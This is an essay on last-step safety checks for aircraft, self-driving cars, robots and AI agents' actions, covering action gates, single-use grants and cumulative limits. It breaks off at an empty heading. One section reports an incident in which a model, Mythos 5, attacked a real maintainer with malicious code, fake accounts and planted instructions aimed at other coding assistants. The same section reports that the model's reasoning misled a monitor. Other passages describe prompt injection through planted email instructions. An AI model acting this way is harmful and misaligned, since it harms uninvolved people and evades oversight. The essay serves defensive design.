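*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, published by the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed the system, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. *Auto GCAS*, published by F-16 maker Lockheed Martin, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, probably because it includes a later rescue. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s, which use a simpler version with a preset altitude instead of a terrain map.

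These numbers are convincing evidence that the system saves lives, because an unconscious pilot in a dive has little other chance. But they don't show how often it failed or intervened unnecessarily. AFRL estimates that it can prevent 98% of such crashes. The system contains no machine learning, as *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes. Its task is also unusually well defined, because the ground doesn't move and the Air Force has a map of it.

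### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

| Time before impact | Speed | What happened |
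|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 71 km/h | Radar detected the pedestrian, and the system classified the pedestrian as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | 72 km/h | The classification changed repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s | 72 km/h | The system classified the pedestrian as a bicycle, but not in the car's path |
| 1.5 s | 70 km/h | The classification returned to "other", partly in the car's lane, and the system planned to steer around |
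| 1.2 s | 70 km/h | The system predicted a bicycle fully in the car's path and found that steering around it was no longer possible |
| 0.2 s | 65 km/h | An alarm sounded, and the system planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 s | 63 km/h | The human operator took the steering wheel |

The system detected the pedestrian early but didn't predict their path correctly. It discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it kept losing the evidence that the pedestrian was crossing the road. Its design also didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

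#### One second without braking

The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and began what Uber called action suppression. It held back braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this pause because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The system didn't alert the operator when the pause began.

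After the pause, the system would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision without exceeding a deceleration of 7 m/s² or changing the deceleration by more than 5 m/s² each second. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow the car gently. It wasn't designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how the pause affected the impact speed. When the pause began, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian and needed 27 metres to stop at 7 m/s². Braking at that rate immediately would have reduced the impact speed from 63 km/h to about 28 km/h. But under the second limit, the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the car would still have hit the pedestrian at about 56 km/h. The latest the car could have started braking and still stopped in time within both limits was a little over two seconds before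 impact.

Removing the pause alone would therefore have helped only slightly. The limit on how quickly braking could increase mattered more, and the wrong predictions mattered most, because they used up more than three seconds in which the car could still have stopped. Auto GCAS also acts late to avoid false alarms, but it does so while the aircraft is still recoverable, whereas Uber's pause began after the car had left its recoverable set.

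#### The backup that Uber had switched off

The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking, which was turned off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to Volvo and Uber, the two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for which system's commands took priority. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of them, because slowing the car would have given the pedestrian time to walk clear. In the other three, the car would have hit the pedestrian at less than 16 km/h. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

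That left the operator as the main backup. Records show that the operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and the operator was looking down until about a second before impact. The NTSB named this distraction the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture a contributing factor. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

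When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had removed the pause, allowed braking to build up four times as fast and let the car brake hard even when it couldn't avoid a collision. The software also kept an object's history when its classification changed. Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and now left Volvo's braking system on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision.

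### Safety filters for robot models

Researchers now place filters like these between VLAs and robot arms. Many of the filters use control barrier functions, which *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes as fast to compute and minimally invasive. The filter changes any command that would bring the arm too close to an obstacle, and the model needs no retraining.

A filter can keep a robot safe and still stop it from doing its job. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a filter that switched between the robot's model and a safety controller prevented the robot from spilling a bag's contents, but also from lifting the bag. One cause was that the filter was trained on examples labelled only "safe" or "failed", so it couldn't measure how close a movement was to failure until the last moment. The study's remedy is to train the filter on a smoother margin so it can make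 small corrections earlier.

A filter's corrections can also push the arm into positions that were rare in the model's training demonstrations, and the model may be unable to continue from there. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) compares two remedies. The first, path-consistent braking, slows the robot along its planned path, which keeps it in familiar positions, but the robot can only wait if an obstacle blocks that path. The second, which the paper adopts, trains the model on demonstrations that complete the same task along different paths, so that it can continue after the filter diverts it.

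Other work from 2026 widens what a filter can protect against. An elbow can hit someone while the gripper stays clear, so *VLPSA* (2026) aims to protect the robot's full body, and *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) considers several parts of the arm at once. Filters usually need redesigning or retraining when the definition of failure changes, so *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) investigates whether one filter could enforce restrictions written in ordinary language. Such a filter would be convenient but harder to verify than a rule about distance, because it would have to interpret language correctly.

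All these filters depend on knowing where the obstacles are. If a filter used the same faulty predictions as the main system, as it might have in Tempe, it would keep calculating a comfortable margin until it was too late. A separate sensor, like the independent level sensor on a petrol tank, protects against this better than a second calculation from the same data.

#### The 2025 revision of ISO 10218

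A new edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, came out in early 2025, replacing the 2011 edition. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers its installation (RoboticsTomorrow, *Updated ISO 10218*, 2025). The standard now includes the requirements for robots that work alongside people, which used to be in a separate document. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few in 2011.

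ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists two further changes to the standard, which now divides robots into two classes with different requirements for their safety functions and covers cybersecurity where it affects safety. Cybersecurity matters for robots that receive commands from a remote model, because an intruder who altered the safety settings could make a protective stop useless.

Robots that have to balance still lack a finished standard of their own. ISO has a committee draft, ISO/CD 25785-1, for industrial robots that actively keep themselves stable, including those with legs.

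## Why the check stands at the last step, and what it misses

Banks, Kubernetes clusters and door locks run their final check just before an action takes effect. Several separate arguments support doing the same for AI agents, though some favour checking slightly before the last step. Checking one action at a time also can't detect harm that comes from a combination of actions.

### Where an action is complete

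An action usually isn't fully specified until shortly before it happens. Suppose a manager tells a shop's agent to "give the customer something for the delay". The agent decides to refund the delivery charge, and the payment software fills in the amount, $12, and the card. Only then can the shop apply a rule such as "no refund above $50".

But an action can also lose context before it takes effect. The signal that turns a smart lock's motor doesn't include who asked to open the door, and a command to a robot's motor contains a position but not the task. A check therefore works best after software has set the last parameter and before it discards the context. For the refund, that point is in the payment software, not the banks' settlement system, which may combine thousands of payments into one transfer.

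Some actions are fully specified much earlier. For example, a human can check the changes in a saved Terraform plan hours before anyone applies them.

### Where all paths meet

A check protects only the paths that pass through it. The usual source for the reference monitor, the component that every access must pass through, is Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists complete mediation among its principles for secure design. This principle requires a system to check every access to every object, including those during start-up, recovery and maintenance.

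Suppose four programs can change the shop's orders: the agent's tool, the staff website, the customers' app and an old maintenance script. A gate in the agent's software checks only the changes made through the agent's tool. If the gate is inside the order database, it checks changes from all four programs and any added later, unless one of them has a password that lets it switch the gate off.

This argument doesn't work for an agent with open internet access, because its actions have no last step in common. An email ends at the recipient's mail server and a forum post at the forum, and the agent's owner controls neither. All the actions pass through the exit from the owner's network, but at that earlier point the owner's software may not be able to tell what a message will do at the other end.

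### Where the facts are current

A check can be correct when it runs and out of date by the time the action happens. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. If the warehouse packs an order just after the agent reads that it is pending, the shop may cancel it when it is already in a van.

The risk grows with the length of the gap. If relevant changes happen at random at a rate $r$, the chance that at least one falls within a gap of length $g$ is

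$$1 - e^{-rg}.$$

If the warehouse starts on a pending order after two hours on average, there is a 22% chance that the check is out of date when the cancellation comes 30 minutes later, perhaps because a human had to approve it. With a gap of 10 milliseconds, the chance is about one in 700,000. A gap that short is realistic for software, since Fatmi reports that 95% of the gate's decisions took less than 10 milliseconds on a single workstation.

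The order's status can change, and Wu and colleagues point out that evidence can also expire and someone can replace the policy. For similar reasons, Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of systems that save time by remembering the results of earlier checks.

A database can close the gap completely by combining the check and the change in one command, such as "set this order to cancelled if it is still pending". *AI Space Physics* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) generalises this into a law that the decision, its record and the effect must happen as a single indivisible step. That is possible when one database holds everything, but the shop can't commit its own record and a bank's in a single step unless the bank's system takes part. The shop can at least store the decision before it sends the payment. If its software crashes in between, the record shows that the gate approved the payment but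 not whether the payment happened, the same uncertainty as after a lost acknowledgement.

Checking late also doesn't help if the check relies on wrong information. A stuck level gauge gives the same false reading a millisecond before the valve opens as it did an hour earlier. If the customer calls to keep the order after all, the order database won't show that until someone enters it.

### Whether the check has to trust the model

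A gate that reads only the action doesn't depend on the model's judgement. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, illustrates why this matters. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one cybersecurity exercise with several models. In ten of them, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. On 28 July 2026, staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's systems and contained the incident within about an hour.

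Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off.

The exercise was to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. In the worst run, Mythos 5 instead targeted the maintainer of an unrelated software project. It submitted malicious code and created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. It also planted instructions to try to mislead other AI coding assistants. It referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the simulation. The institute says the attack caused no real-world harm.

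#### What the model said and what it did

The institute then rebuilt the situation without internet access. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took a summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the code. They added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Mythos 5 then either continued the task, with another program simulating the results of its tool calls, or answered direct questions about it.

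With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it went on attacking, or at least preparing an attack, in all 25 runs. When the summary also contained a section stating "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still continued in 3 of 25 runs. The explicit ban worked far better than the facts that should have led the model to the same conclusion.

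Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, since Järviniemi and colleagues found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in just three models when they asked only whether the maintainer was real. The newer Opus 5.5 never attacked in these runs, though this may be partly because it more often suspected a test. All the experiments used simulated cybersecurity exercises, so the rates may be very different for agents doing other work, such as customer service.

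Mythos 5's answers were often better than its behaviour, so asking a model may still be useful. A gate could ask a model whether an action would harm anyone, and refuse the action if the answer is yes. But with fewer than about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually gave the wrong answer, and it became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on. A gate that asks the acting model would therefore work worst when the facts are unclear and the task is long.

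A gate that reads the model's reasoning has a similar weakness. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument that the models gave for concluding that the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers also keep such files. They also report that, in a separate incident at Anthropic, one of the company's monitors would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model's reasoning made its actions seem justified. A gate that compares a message's destination with a list of the exercise's computers can't make this mistake, because it doesn't read the reasoning.

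#### Barriers outside the model

Ordinary technical barriers stopped some attacks that Mythos 5's judgement didn't. In a wider test with 100 simulated scenarios, it tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs. When it didn't, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, such as a blocked email port or a human-verification test that kept it from opening an account. Other models, including Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, mostly held back because they considered an attack harmful or out of scope. This suggests that Mythos 5 would attack more often with fewer obstacles.

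UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". This supports a check outside the model, but not necessarily at the last step. In the original incident, the last step before the code could reach other people was the maintainer's decision to accept it, and the fake accounts were an attempt to influence that decision.

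The institute's own last chance to stop the action was at the exit from its network. A check there would have had to distinguish malicious code from the contributions that strangers make to software projects every day. Blocking the internet altogether is much easier, and Anthropic notes that open access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests.

### What only the endpoint can confirm

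*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) makes a more general argument for checking at the end. Its example is copying a file from one computer's disk to another's. The network can check every packet it carries, but the first computer may misread the file, or the second may save it incorrectly. The reliable method is for the second computer to read the saved copy back from its disk and calculate a checksum, a short value that depends on the whole file. If this doesn't match the original's checksum, the computers try again.

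One network at MIT checked data on every link between its gateways, the computers that connect smaller networks, but not while a gateway was storing it. Programmers assumed that the network was reliable. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million and, over time, damaged the source files of an operating system. The files' owners ended up comparing them by hand with old printouts.

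An agent's command also passes through several components, and each can handle it correctly without anyone confirming the final result. Saltzer and colleagues describe the acknowledgement an application really needs as "I did it". When a person operates a smart lock by voice, for example, only the lock can report that the bolt has moved.

The comparison is limited because a file can easily be copied again. If a payment goes to the wrong account, a check afterwards reveals the mistake but doesn't bring the money back. The receiving system therefore has to check an irreversible action before committing it and confirm the result afterwards.

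The end-to-end argument also depends on which end has the necessary knowledge. The payment software can confirm that $12 went to the right card, but only the manager who asked for "something for the delay" can confirm that they meant a refund and not a voucher. When the question is what someone wanted, the argument supports checking with that person, usually before the agent starts.

### The cost of refusing late

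Early checks can save a lot of wasted work. On a network that loses one message in 100, a file that takes 100 messages arrives complete only 37% of the time. Saltzer and colleagues therefore accept checks inside the network to improve performance, but not to replace the final check. They add that their argument "does not tell us where to put the early checks".

The same arithmetic applies to an agent's task. If a gate refuses 2% of actions, independently of each other, an agent completes only 67% of 20-action tasks without a refusal. If checking the plan beforehand removes nine in ten of those refusals, the figure rises to 96%.

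A late refusal can also leave someone worse off than if the agent had done nothing. Suppose a customer wants to exchange a pair of shoes for a larger size. The agent cancels the original order, and the gate then refuses the new one because the customer's account needs a review. By the time staff finish the review, both sizes have sold out. If the agent's software had checked both actions before starting, the customer would still have the first pair.

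Such an early check can go out of date too. The shop could reserve the larger pair for 15 minutes while the agent works, but then other customers couldn't buy it. Early checks can also raise more false alarms, which is why the F-16's ground collision system waits until the pilot has almost no time left to act.

### The purpose behind an action

An action's final form often reveals little about its purpose. In the PocketOS incident, Railway's server received only a valid deletion request. A reviewer who knew the agent was trying to fix a credential problem would probably have asked why that required deleting a disk.

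An agent's stated purpose is hard to trust because the agent supplies it. Mythos 5's reasoning, for example, described an attack on a stranger as part of an exercise. A user's request is more trustworthy, especially if software stores it before the agent reads any outside material.

Wu and colleagues use such a record to give the final check information about the purpose. The record fixes some parts of the request and lists the details the agent may still choose. For the delayed delivery, it might fix the customer, the order and a maximum of $20, but let the agent choose between a refund and a voucher. The gate then compares the final action with the record. This works less well for a request like "sort out this complaint", which sets hardly any limits. Someone also still has to turn the request into a record without misunderstanding it.

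Fatmi deliberately keeps the gate from judging intent or meaning, arguing that those judgments would undermine guarantees such as always making the same decision for the same input. That choice is reasonable for a component that has to be predictable, but it means the gate will approve a harmful action every time, as long as the action breaks no rule.

### Ten refunds that break a limit

A gate that checks one action at a time can approve every step of a harmful sequence. Suppose the shop's gate allows refunds of up to $100 each. The shop also wants no customer to receive more than $500 a day without a manager's approval, but the gate doesn't keep a total. If hidden instructions in a customer's message cause the agent to issue that customer ten $90 refunds in one day, the gate will allow all ten, for a total of $900.

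The obvious remedy is a cumulative limit. The gate allows a refund only if

$$S + a \le L,$$

where $S$ is the total it has already allowed in the period, $a$ is the new refund and $L$ is the limit.

After five refunds of $90, the total is $450. The sixth would raise it to $540, so the gate refuses it. But the result depends on how the shop counts, as the table shows for ten such refunds.

| What the gate counts | How the agent issues the refunds | Refunds allowed | Total |
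|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, only each refund's size | All in one afternoon | 10 | $900 |
| Total per customer and calendar day | All in one afternoon | 5 | $450 |
| Total per customer and calendar day | Five just before midnight, five just after | 10 | $900 |
| Total per customer in the last 24 hours | Five just before midnight, five just after | 5 | $450 |
| Total per customer in the last 24 hours | Five each to two accounts of the same person | 10 | $900 |
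| Total per agent in the last 24 hours | Five each to two accounts of the same person | 5 | $450 |

The last rule stops the agent in this example, but it would also stop an honest agent at its sixth customer of the day. None of the rules stops an attacker who collects $450 every day, which adds up to $13,500 in 30 days.

A cumulative limit has its own gap between check and use. Suppose the total is $360 and two copies of the agent each request a $90 refund at the same moment. If the gate reads the total for both requests before updating it, each appears to bring it to $450. The gate allows both, and the true total becomes $540. The gate therefore has to update the total in the same step as the approval. If a refund then times out, it is safer to keep counting it, but a refund that never happened may use up part of the customer's limit.

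#### Gradual drift

In an industrial plant, a limit on the size of each change doesn't limit the total change. If an optimiser may raise a tank's target level by at most 0.1 metres at a time, ten permitted changes can move it from 8 metres to 9. A second rule could require the target to stay within 0.5 metres of an engineer-approved value of 8 metres, which would stop the sixth change. This works only if the approved value stays fixed. If software updates it to match recent operation, the permitted range moves with the target.

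#### Reading and then sending

Leaking data also takes at least two steps, each of which may be harmless alone. Saltzer and Schroeder call the protection against this "confinement", in which the system lets a program use data but prevents the program from releasing it. A gate can approximate confinement by tracking what the agent has read and blocking later messages to outsiders, much like the gate with a memory that Waghmare and Sufi tested on recorded attacks.

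A strict version of this rule would make a customer-service agent useless, because it has to read a customer's record and then write to that customer. A better rule would allow the customer's own data in the message but nobody else's. The software then has to track which data went into each message, which is hard once a model has summarised or paraphrased it. The gate's records also have to cover several agents and days, since one agent could save a summary on Monday and another could send it on Tuesday.

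#### What a history can't show

History-aware rules catch only the sequences that someone anticipated. Romanchuk and Bondar also prove a limit on what any record of an agent's visible actions can reveal. If an observer records at most $R$ bits per step, there are at most $2^{Rt}$ possible records after $t$ steps. If the number of possible internal states grows faster than that, two different states must eventually produce the same record.

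The proof relies on that assumption about growth, but the basic problem is easy to see in the shop. One agent may issue three refunds because the goods were faulty, and another may issue the same three because of planted instructions. A gate that records only the refunds can't tell the agents apart. Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that owners should enforce limits on what crosses the boundary rather than try to reconstruct an agent's hidden state. A cumulative limit follows this advice because it caps the loss whatever the agent's reason.

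### Steps that extend an agent's reach

Some steps change nothing outside the system but let an agent do more later. In Romanchuk and Bondar's example, an agent installs a connector for making payments and obtains a credential for deploying software, but doesn't use either. A gate that covers only outside effects would not check either step. Romanchuk and Bondar call such steps second-order effects and want them to require approval, just as payments do.

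Saltzer and Schroeder described a similar problem in 1975. To find out whether a user could read a file, one must check both the list of people with access and whether the user can change that list, or change who is allowed to change it, and so on.

Romanchuk and Bondar distinguish two kinds of expansion. In a structural expansion, the tools, permissions, running agents or connections between them change. In a policy expansion, all of these stay the same, but new rules make more sequences of outside effects possible:

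$$\text{Reach}_H(\text{old rules}) \subsetneq \text{Reach}_H(\text{new rules}).$$

$\text{Reach}_H$ is the set of all sequences of outside effects the system could produce within $H$ steps. The symbol means that the new set contains every sequence in the old one and at least one more.

This definition can miss important changes. The sequences consist of types of effect, such as payments and messages, each with a risk class. Raising the shop's refund limit from $100 to $500 counts as an expansion only if the shop has put larger refunds in a separate class. The definition also misses a new rule whose consequences appear only after more than $H$ steps.

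The definition of structural expansion is too broad. It covers any change to the tools or permissions, so even removing a tool counts. Romanchuk and Bondar accept that the definition will include some harmless changes, but including removals could be dangerous. If someone discovers that an agent is misusing a tool, they shouldn't have to wait for approval to take it away.

An agent can also gain new powers without installing anything, as the agent at PocketOS did when it found a token. A gate for new tools and permissions would have missed this unless it also counted reading a credential as gaining a new permission. Keeping such tokens out of the agent's reach would be more reliable, because the gate might not detect every credential.

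Approving every expansion also takes time, and Romanchuk and Bondar argue that an organisation's capacity for review has to keep up as its agents gain powers. Suppose a company runs 50 agents, and each requests four new tools or permissions a week. At 15 minutes per request, the reviews take 50 hours a week, which is more than one full-time job. The company could approve low-risk requests automatically, but permissions can be dangerous in combination, just as actions can. Permission to read customer files and permission to send email may each seem low-risk, but together they let an agent leak the files.

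## How a check ties permission to one exact action

An ordinary credential covers a whole class of actions. The token at PocketOS, for example, worked for any request to the company's Railway account. A grant permits only one exact action, once. AP2's payment mandates use a similar idea for purchases. The EBL-Core specification by Wu and colleagues and Fatmi's Faramesh gate apply it to agents' actions in general.

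### One transfer, step by step

Suppose a finance department tells its agent to pay a supplier, Alice, up to $10,000 from the company's main account. The numbers here follow an example by Wu and colleagues, who use a digital currency instead of a bank transfer. Software stores the instruction, which expires after 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. The agent then proposes to send $7,500, and the transfer goes through seven steps:

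1. The gate rewrites the proposal in a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and exactly one value in each.
2. It computes a fingerprint of this form, which is a hash like the one in AP2's mandates.
3. It evaluates the company's rules against current facts, such as the account's balance.
4. It records the decision, whether it allows or refuses the transfer.
5. If every rule allows the transfer, the gate issues a grant for that fingerprint.
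6. When the payment software presents the grant, the gate checks the transfer again.
7. The gate marks the grant as used, and the payment software sends the money.

The first step is necessary because agents can describe the same action in different ways. One proposal might give the amount as "7500" and the next as "7,500.00", which would produce different fingerprints. Fatmi describes three requests to send the same email. One has its fields in a different order and another has an extra empty field, but the gate converts all three to identical text.

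A standard form also leaves out whatever its designers thought didn't matter, which can be dangerous. If the form omits the currency but the bank's software uses it, transfers of 7,500 dollars and 7,500 pounds get the same fingerprint, and a grant for one works for the other. Wu and colleagues therefore require the form to include every field that could affect the action, but they concede that no format can guarantee this for effects nobody has thought of.

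A matching fingerprint shows only that two actions are the same. Anyone can compute one, so it doesn't show that anybody approved the action.

#### Rules and evidence

EBL-Core has two sets of rules, a root policy and an operational policy. In the example, the root policy allows at most $10,000 and requires an approved recipient and a sufficient balance. The operational policy, which is meant to change more often, lowers the limit to $9,000 and requires approval from a certain number of people. It can add restrictions but never remove any, so someone who can edit only the operational policy can't switch off the balance check.

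The gate labels the evidence for each requirement "valid", "unknown", "missing", "expired" or "conflict", and only "valid" evidence satisfies the requirement. If one record lists Alice as approved and another as suspended, the gate refuses the transfer rather than choosing between them. It also isn't allowed to supply missing evidence itself. If someone supplies a missing approval, the gate has to make a new decision.

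The gate's input must contain every fact needed for the decision, because the gate may not look anything up while deciding. A second program can therefore recompute the decision from the same input and should get the same result. This makes the decision easy to verify later, but if the input contains a wrong balance, both programs will make the same mistake.

#### Decision, grant and use

EBL-Core's main contribution is to separate the decision, the grant and the use of the grant. The decision is a document that identifies the exact transfer, the versions of the rules and the evidence. It carries no authority, so the company can give it to an auditor without giving the auditor the power to pay. Only the grant carries authority, and using it requires another check.

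That second check determines whether the transfer, the rules and the evidence are still the same, and whether the rules still allow the transfer. If the decision came 100 seconds after the instruction, the grant can last at most another 900 seconds, because it can't remain valid after the instruction it is based on expires.

### When something changes after approval

| What happens | What the gate does |
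|---|---|
| The agent changes the amount to $8,500 | It refuses, because the fingerprint no longer matches, although $8,500 is within both limits |
| Someone presents the grant a second time | It refuses, because the first use has already consumed the grant |
| The approval record expires | It refuses until it has made a new decision with new evidence |
| The company lowers its limit to $8,000 | It refuses, because the rules have a new version, although $7,500 is still within the limit |
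| The rule service stops responding | It refuses, because it can't complete the second check |

The fourth row shows how strict the design is. Wu and colleagues require the rules to be exactly the same version, even if someone has shown that the new version is no more permissive. The facts about the account must also match exactly, and in their example these include the ledger's version number. If a customer deposits $50 and the ledger's version changes, the gate refuses the $7,500 transfer, although the account now holds more money. On a busy account, grants could keep becoming invalid before anyone uses them. A company could avoid this by recording only the facts its rules depend on, such as "balance above $7,500", but it would have to be sure it hadn't left out anything important.

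#### Using a grant only once

To make a grant single-use, servers need a shared record in which only one of them can change the grant from "issued" to "consumed". If they rely only on each grant having a unique number, two servers could each receive the same grant, find no record of its number, and both send the money.

Wu and colleagues tested this with 100 grants and 32 simultaneous attempts to use each one. Exactly one attempt succeeded for each grant. In another 100 trials, one program tried to use a grant while another tried to revoke it. The first change recorded decided the outcome, and no action followed a revocation.

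EBL-Core also requires the final check, the change to "consumed" and the transfer to happen as one indivisible step. As with the shop's payments, this isn't possible unless the bank's system takes part. A company could instead mark the grant as consumed first, then use the grant's number as the transfer's idempotency key. Retries are then safe if the bank honours the key.

A single-use grant stops the agent from using one approval twice, but the agent could still ask for a second approval of the same payment. EBL-Core's published rules don't limit the number of grants for identical transfers. Fatmi's gate instead tracks the fingerprint of each action that has run and blocks any other action with the same fingerprint unless the rules allow repeats. In a test with a million copies of one request and 64 parallel workers, the action never ran twice.

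Tracking fingerprints has the opposite problem. Next month's rent may go to the same landlord for the same amount, so the gate could wrongly reject it as a duplicate. Including the invoice number in the standard form and allowing only one payment per invoice would help. Each month's rent would then have a different fingerprint, and the gate would block a second payment of the same invoice even if the agent asked for a new grant.

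#### Failing closed

Faramesh blocks an action or puts it on hold if the gate crashes, times out or lacks information. Fatmi reports that it did so in all 200 tests with a timeout or an emergency switch. EBL-Core likewise does not use a grant if any condition is unresolved.

As with Kubernetes' "Fail" setting, the drawback is that a fault in the gate stops legitimate work. An hour's delay is usually harmless for a supplier's invoice, but staff may need another way to make urgent payments. That method needs its own check, or it becomes an easy way to bypass the gate.

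### Faramesh's speed and records

Fatmi reports a median decision time of 2.24 milliseconds and a 95th percentile of 9.61 milliseconds, using 256 rules on an Apple M1 workstation. Over longer periods, one worker handled 7,800 actions a minute, or one every 7.7 milliseconds. These delays are negligible for a bank transfer, which takes seconds at best. But for a robot arm that gets a new command every 20 milliseconds, a 9.61-millisecond check would take almost half the interval.

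These times cover putting the action in standard form, evaluating the rules and recording the decision, all on one machine. They don't include fetching a balance from a bank or waiting for a human. Faramesh relies on other software to collect such facts beforehand, which keeps decisions fast, but the facts may already be out of date.

Faramesh's distinct contribution is its record of decisions. Each entry contains the action's fingerprint, the version of the rules, a hash of the relevant facts, the decision and the time. It also contains a hash of the previous entry, so the hashes no longer match if someone alters or removes an old entry. The record includes refusals, which a log of completed payments would not.

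The company can use these records to try out a stricter rule. The gate re-evaluates old actions under the new rule, without carrying them out, and shows which ones it would now refuse. Fatmi found some decisions that changed this way in a test but doesn't say how many. Fatmi also claims that an entry contains everything needed to repeat a decision. This can't be right for an entry that contains only hashes, because nobody can work out an account balance from its hash. The company also has to store the original actions, rules and facts, as Fatmi acknowledges elsewhere in the paper.

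### Who chose each value

A transfer can satisfy every rule even though the wrong person chose the recipient. Suppose the agent reads an email that claims the payment for Alice's invoice should go to Bob, another approved supplier. A rule that checks only whether the recipient is an approved supplier would allow the payment.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a gate that checks where the authority for each field comes from. For the transfer, the recipient would have to come from a trusted source, such as the finance department's instruction. The email could supply the invoice number, but only after trusted code had validated it for that one field. The agent could quote the email in a note to colleagues, but the quotation would carry no authority. If another agent later read the note, its gate would have to treat the text as untrusted again.

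The gate checks what influenced the choice of a value as well as where the value itself came from. If the email leads the agent to pick Bob from the company's own supplier list, Bob's account number comes from a trusted source but the choice of Bob doesn't, so the gate would refuse the transfer.

An action has to pass six steps:

1. The gate puts the proposed action in a standard form, called an action manifest.
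2. It checks that each protected field got its value from a source with authority over that field.
3. It checks the exact effect of any content that the receiving system will interpret, such as a database command.
4. It checks that the call may happen at all, including any retry or scheduled repeat.
5. It uses up a single-use permission for this call and receives a "lease" to carry it out.
6. It carries out the action only through the path it controls.

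The third step is needed because identical text can have different effects. For example, a code change may be harmless in one version of a program and break another. The gate therefore approves the resulting change to particular files in a particular version.

The fourth step covers a case the field checks miss. If a line in an email causes the agent to repeat a transfer, every value may be correct even though nobody with authority asked for the second transfer.

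#### What the tests found

In 192 test cases, a gate that checked only whether a call was well formed let untrusted text fill a protected field every time, while the full gate never did. Santos-Grueiro also built three simplified gates, each with only some of the checks. They stopped between 8 and 12 of 20 attacks, while the full gate stopped all 20 and allowed all six legitimate actions. But the cases were designed around the weaknesses the full gate addresses, so they show what each check is for, not how well the gate would handle attacks its designer hadn't considered.

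When test cases offered an unauthorised value, open-weight models chose it in 196 of 300 cases. A prompt explaining the rules reduced this to 67, which would still be far too many for a company's payments. The gate blocked all of these proposals.

The largest test used AgentDojo, a public test environment for attacks on agents that use tools. Agents completed the task safely in 199 of 720 episodes, and Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised field, effect or call among the actions that the full gate admitted. The 720 episodes combine six set-ups, so the 28% completion rate doesn't measure the gate alone. Only 204 actions went through the full check of exact effects.

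#### What 231 of 400 says about usefulness

In a second test, agents worked on software repositories for 400 episodes, all with the full gate. They completed 231 tasks safely, or 58%, again with no observed escapes. The other 169 episodes failed for three different reasons.

| Outcome | Episodes | Did the gate cost a success? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent completed the task safely | 231 | No |
| The software couldn't read the model's output | 73 | Possibly, if a looser format would have worked |
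| The proposed effect got no authorisation | 61 | Possibly, if the proposal was legitimate |
| The gate allowed the action, but the task failed | 35 | Probably not |

The gate may therefore have prevented no successes or as many as 134, about a third of all episodes. The number is unclear because Santos-Grueiro doesn't report how agents without the gate did on the same tasks. Some of the 61 refusals may have been correct, and some of the 73 unreadable outputs would have failed anyway. Newer models would probably also produce fewer unreadable outputs. When an action did go through, the agent completed the task in 231 of 266 episodes, or 87%, so usefulness depends mainly on how often legitimate actions fail to go through.

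Writing the rules also takes work. Santos-Grueiro classified 149 fields for 24 kinds of action. An audit of these rules found 18 problems, nine of them serious, such as approvals in ordinary language and content that nobody had recognised as capable of causing an effect. According to the audit, none of them remained a blocker in the final rules. A company without a specialist might not find such mistakes, and the gate would then consistently enforce the wrong rules.

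### Faramesh's coverage figures

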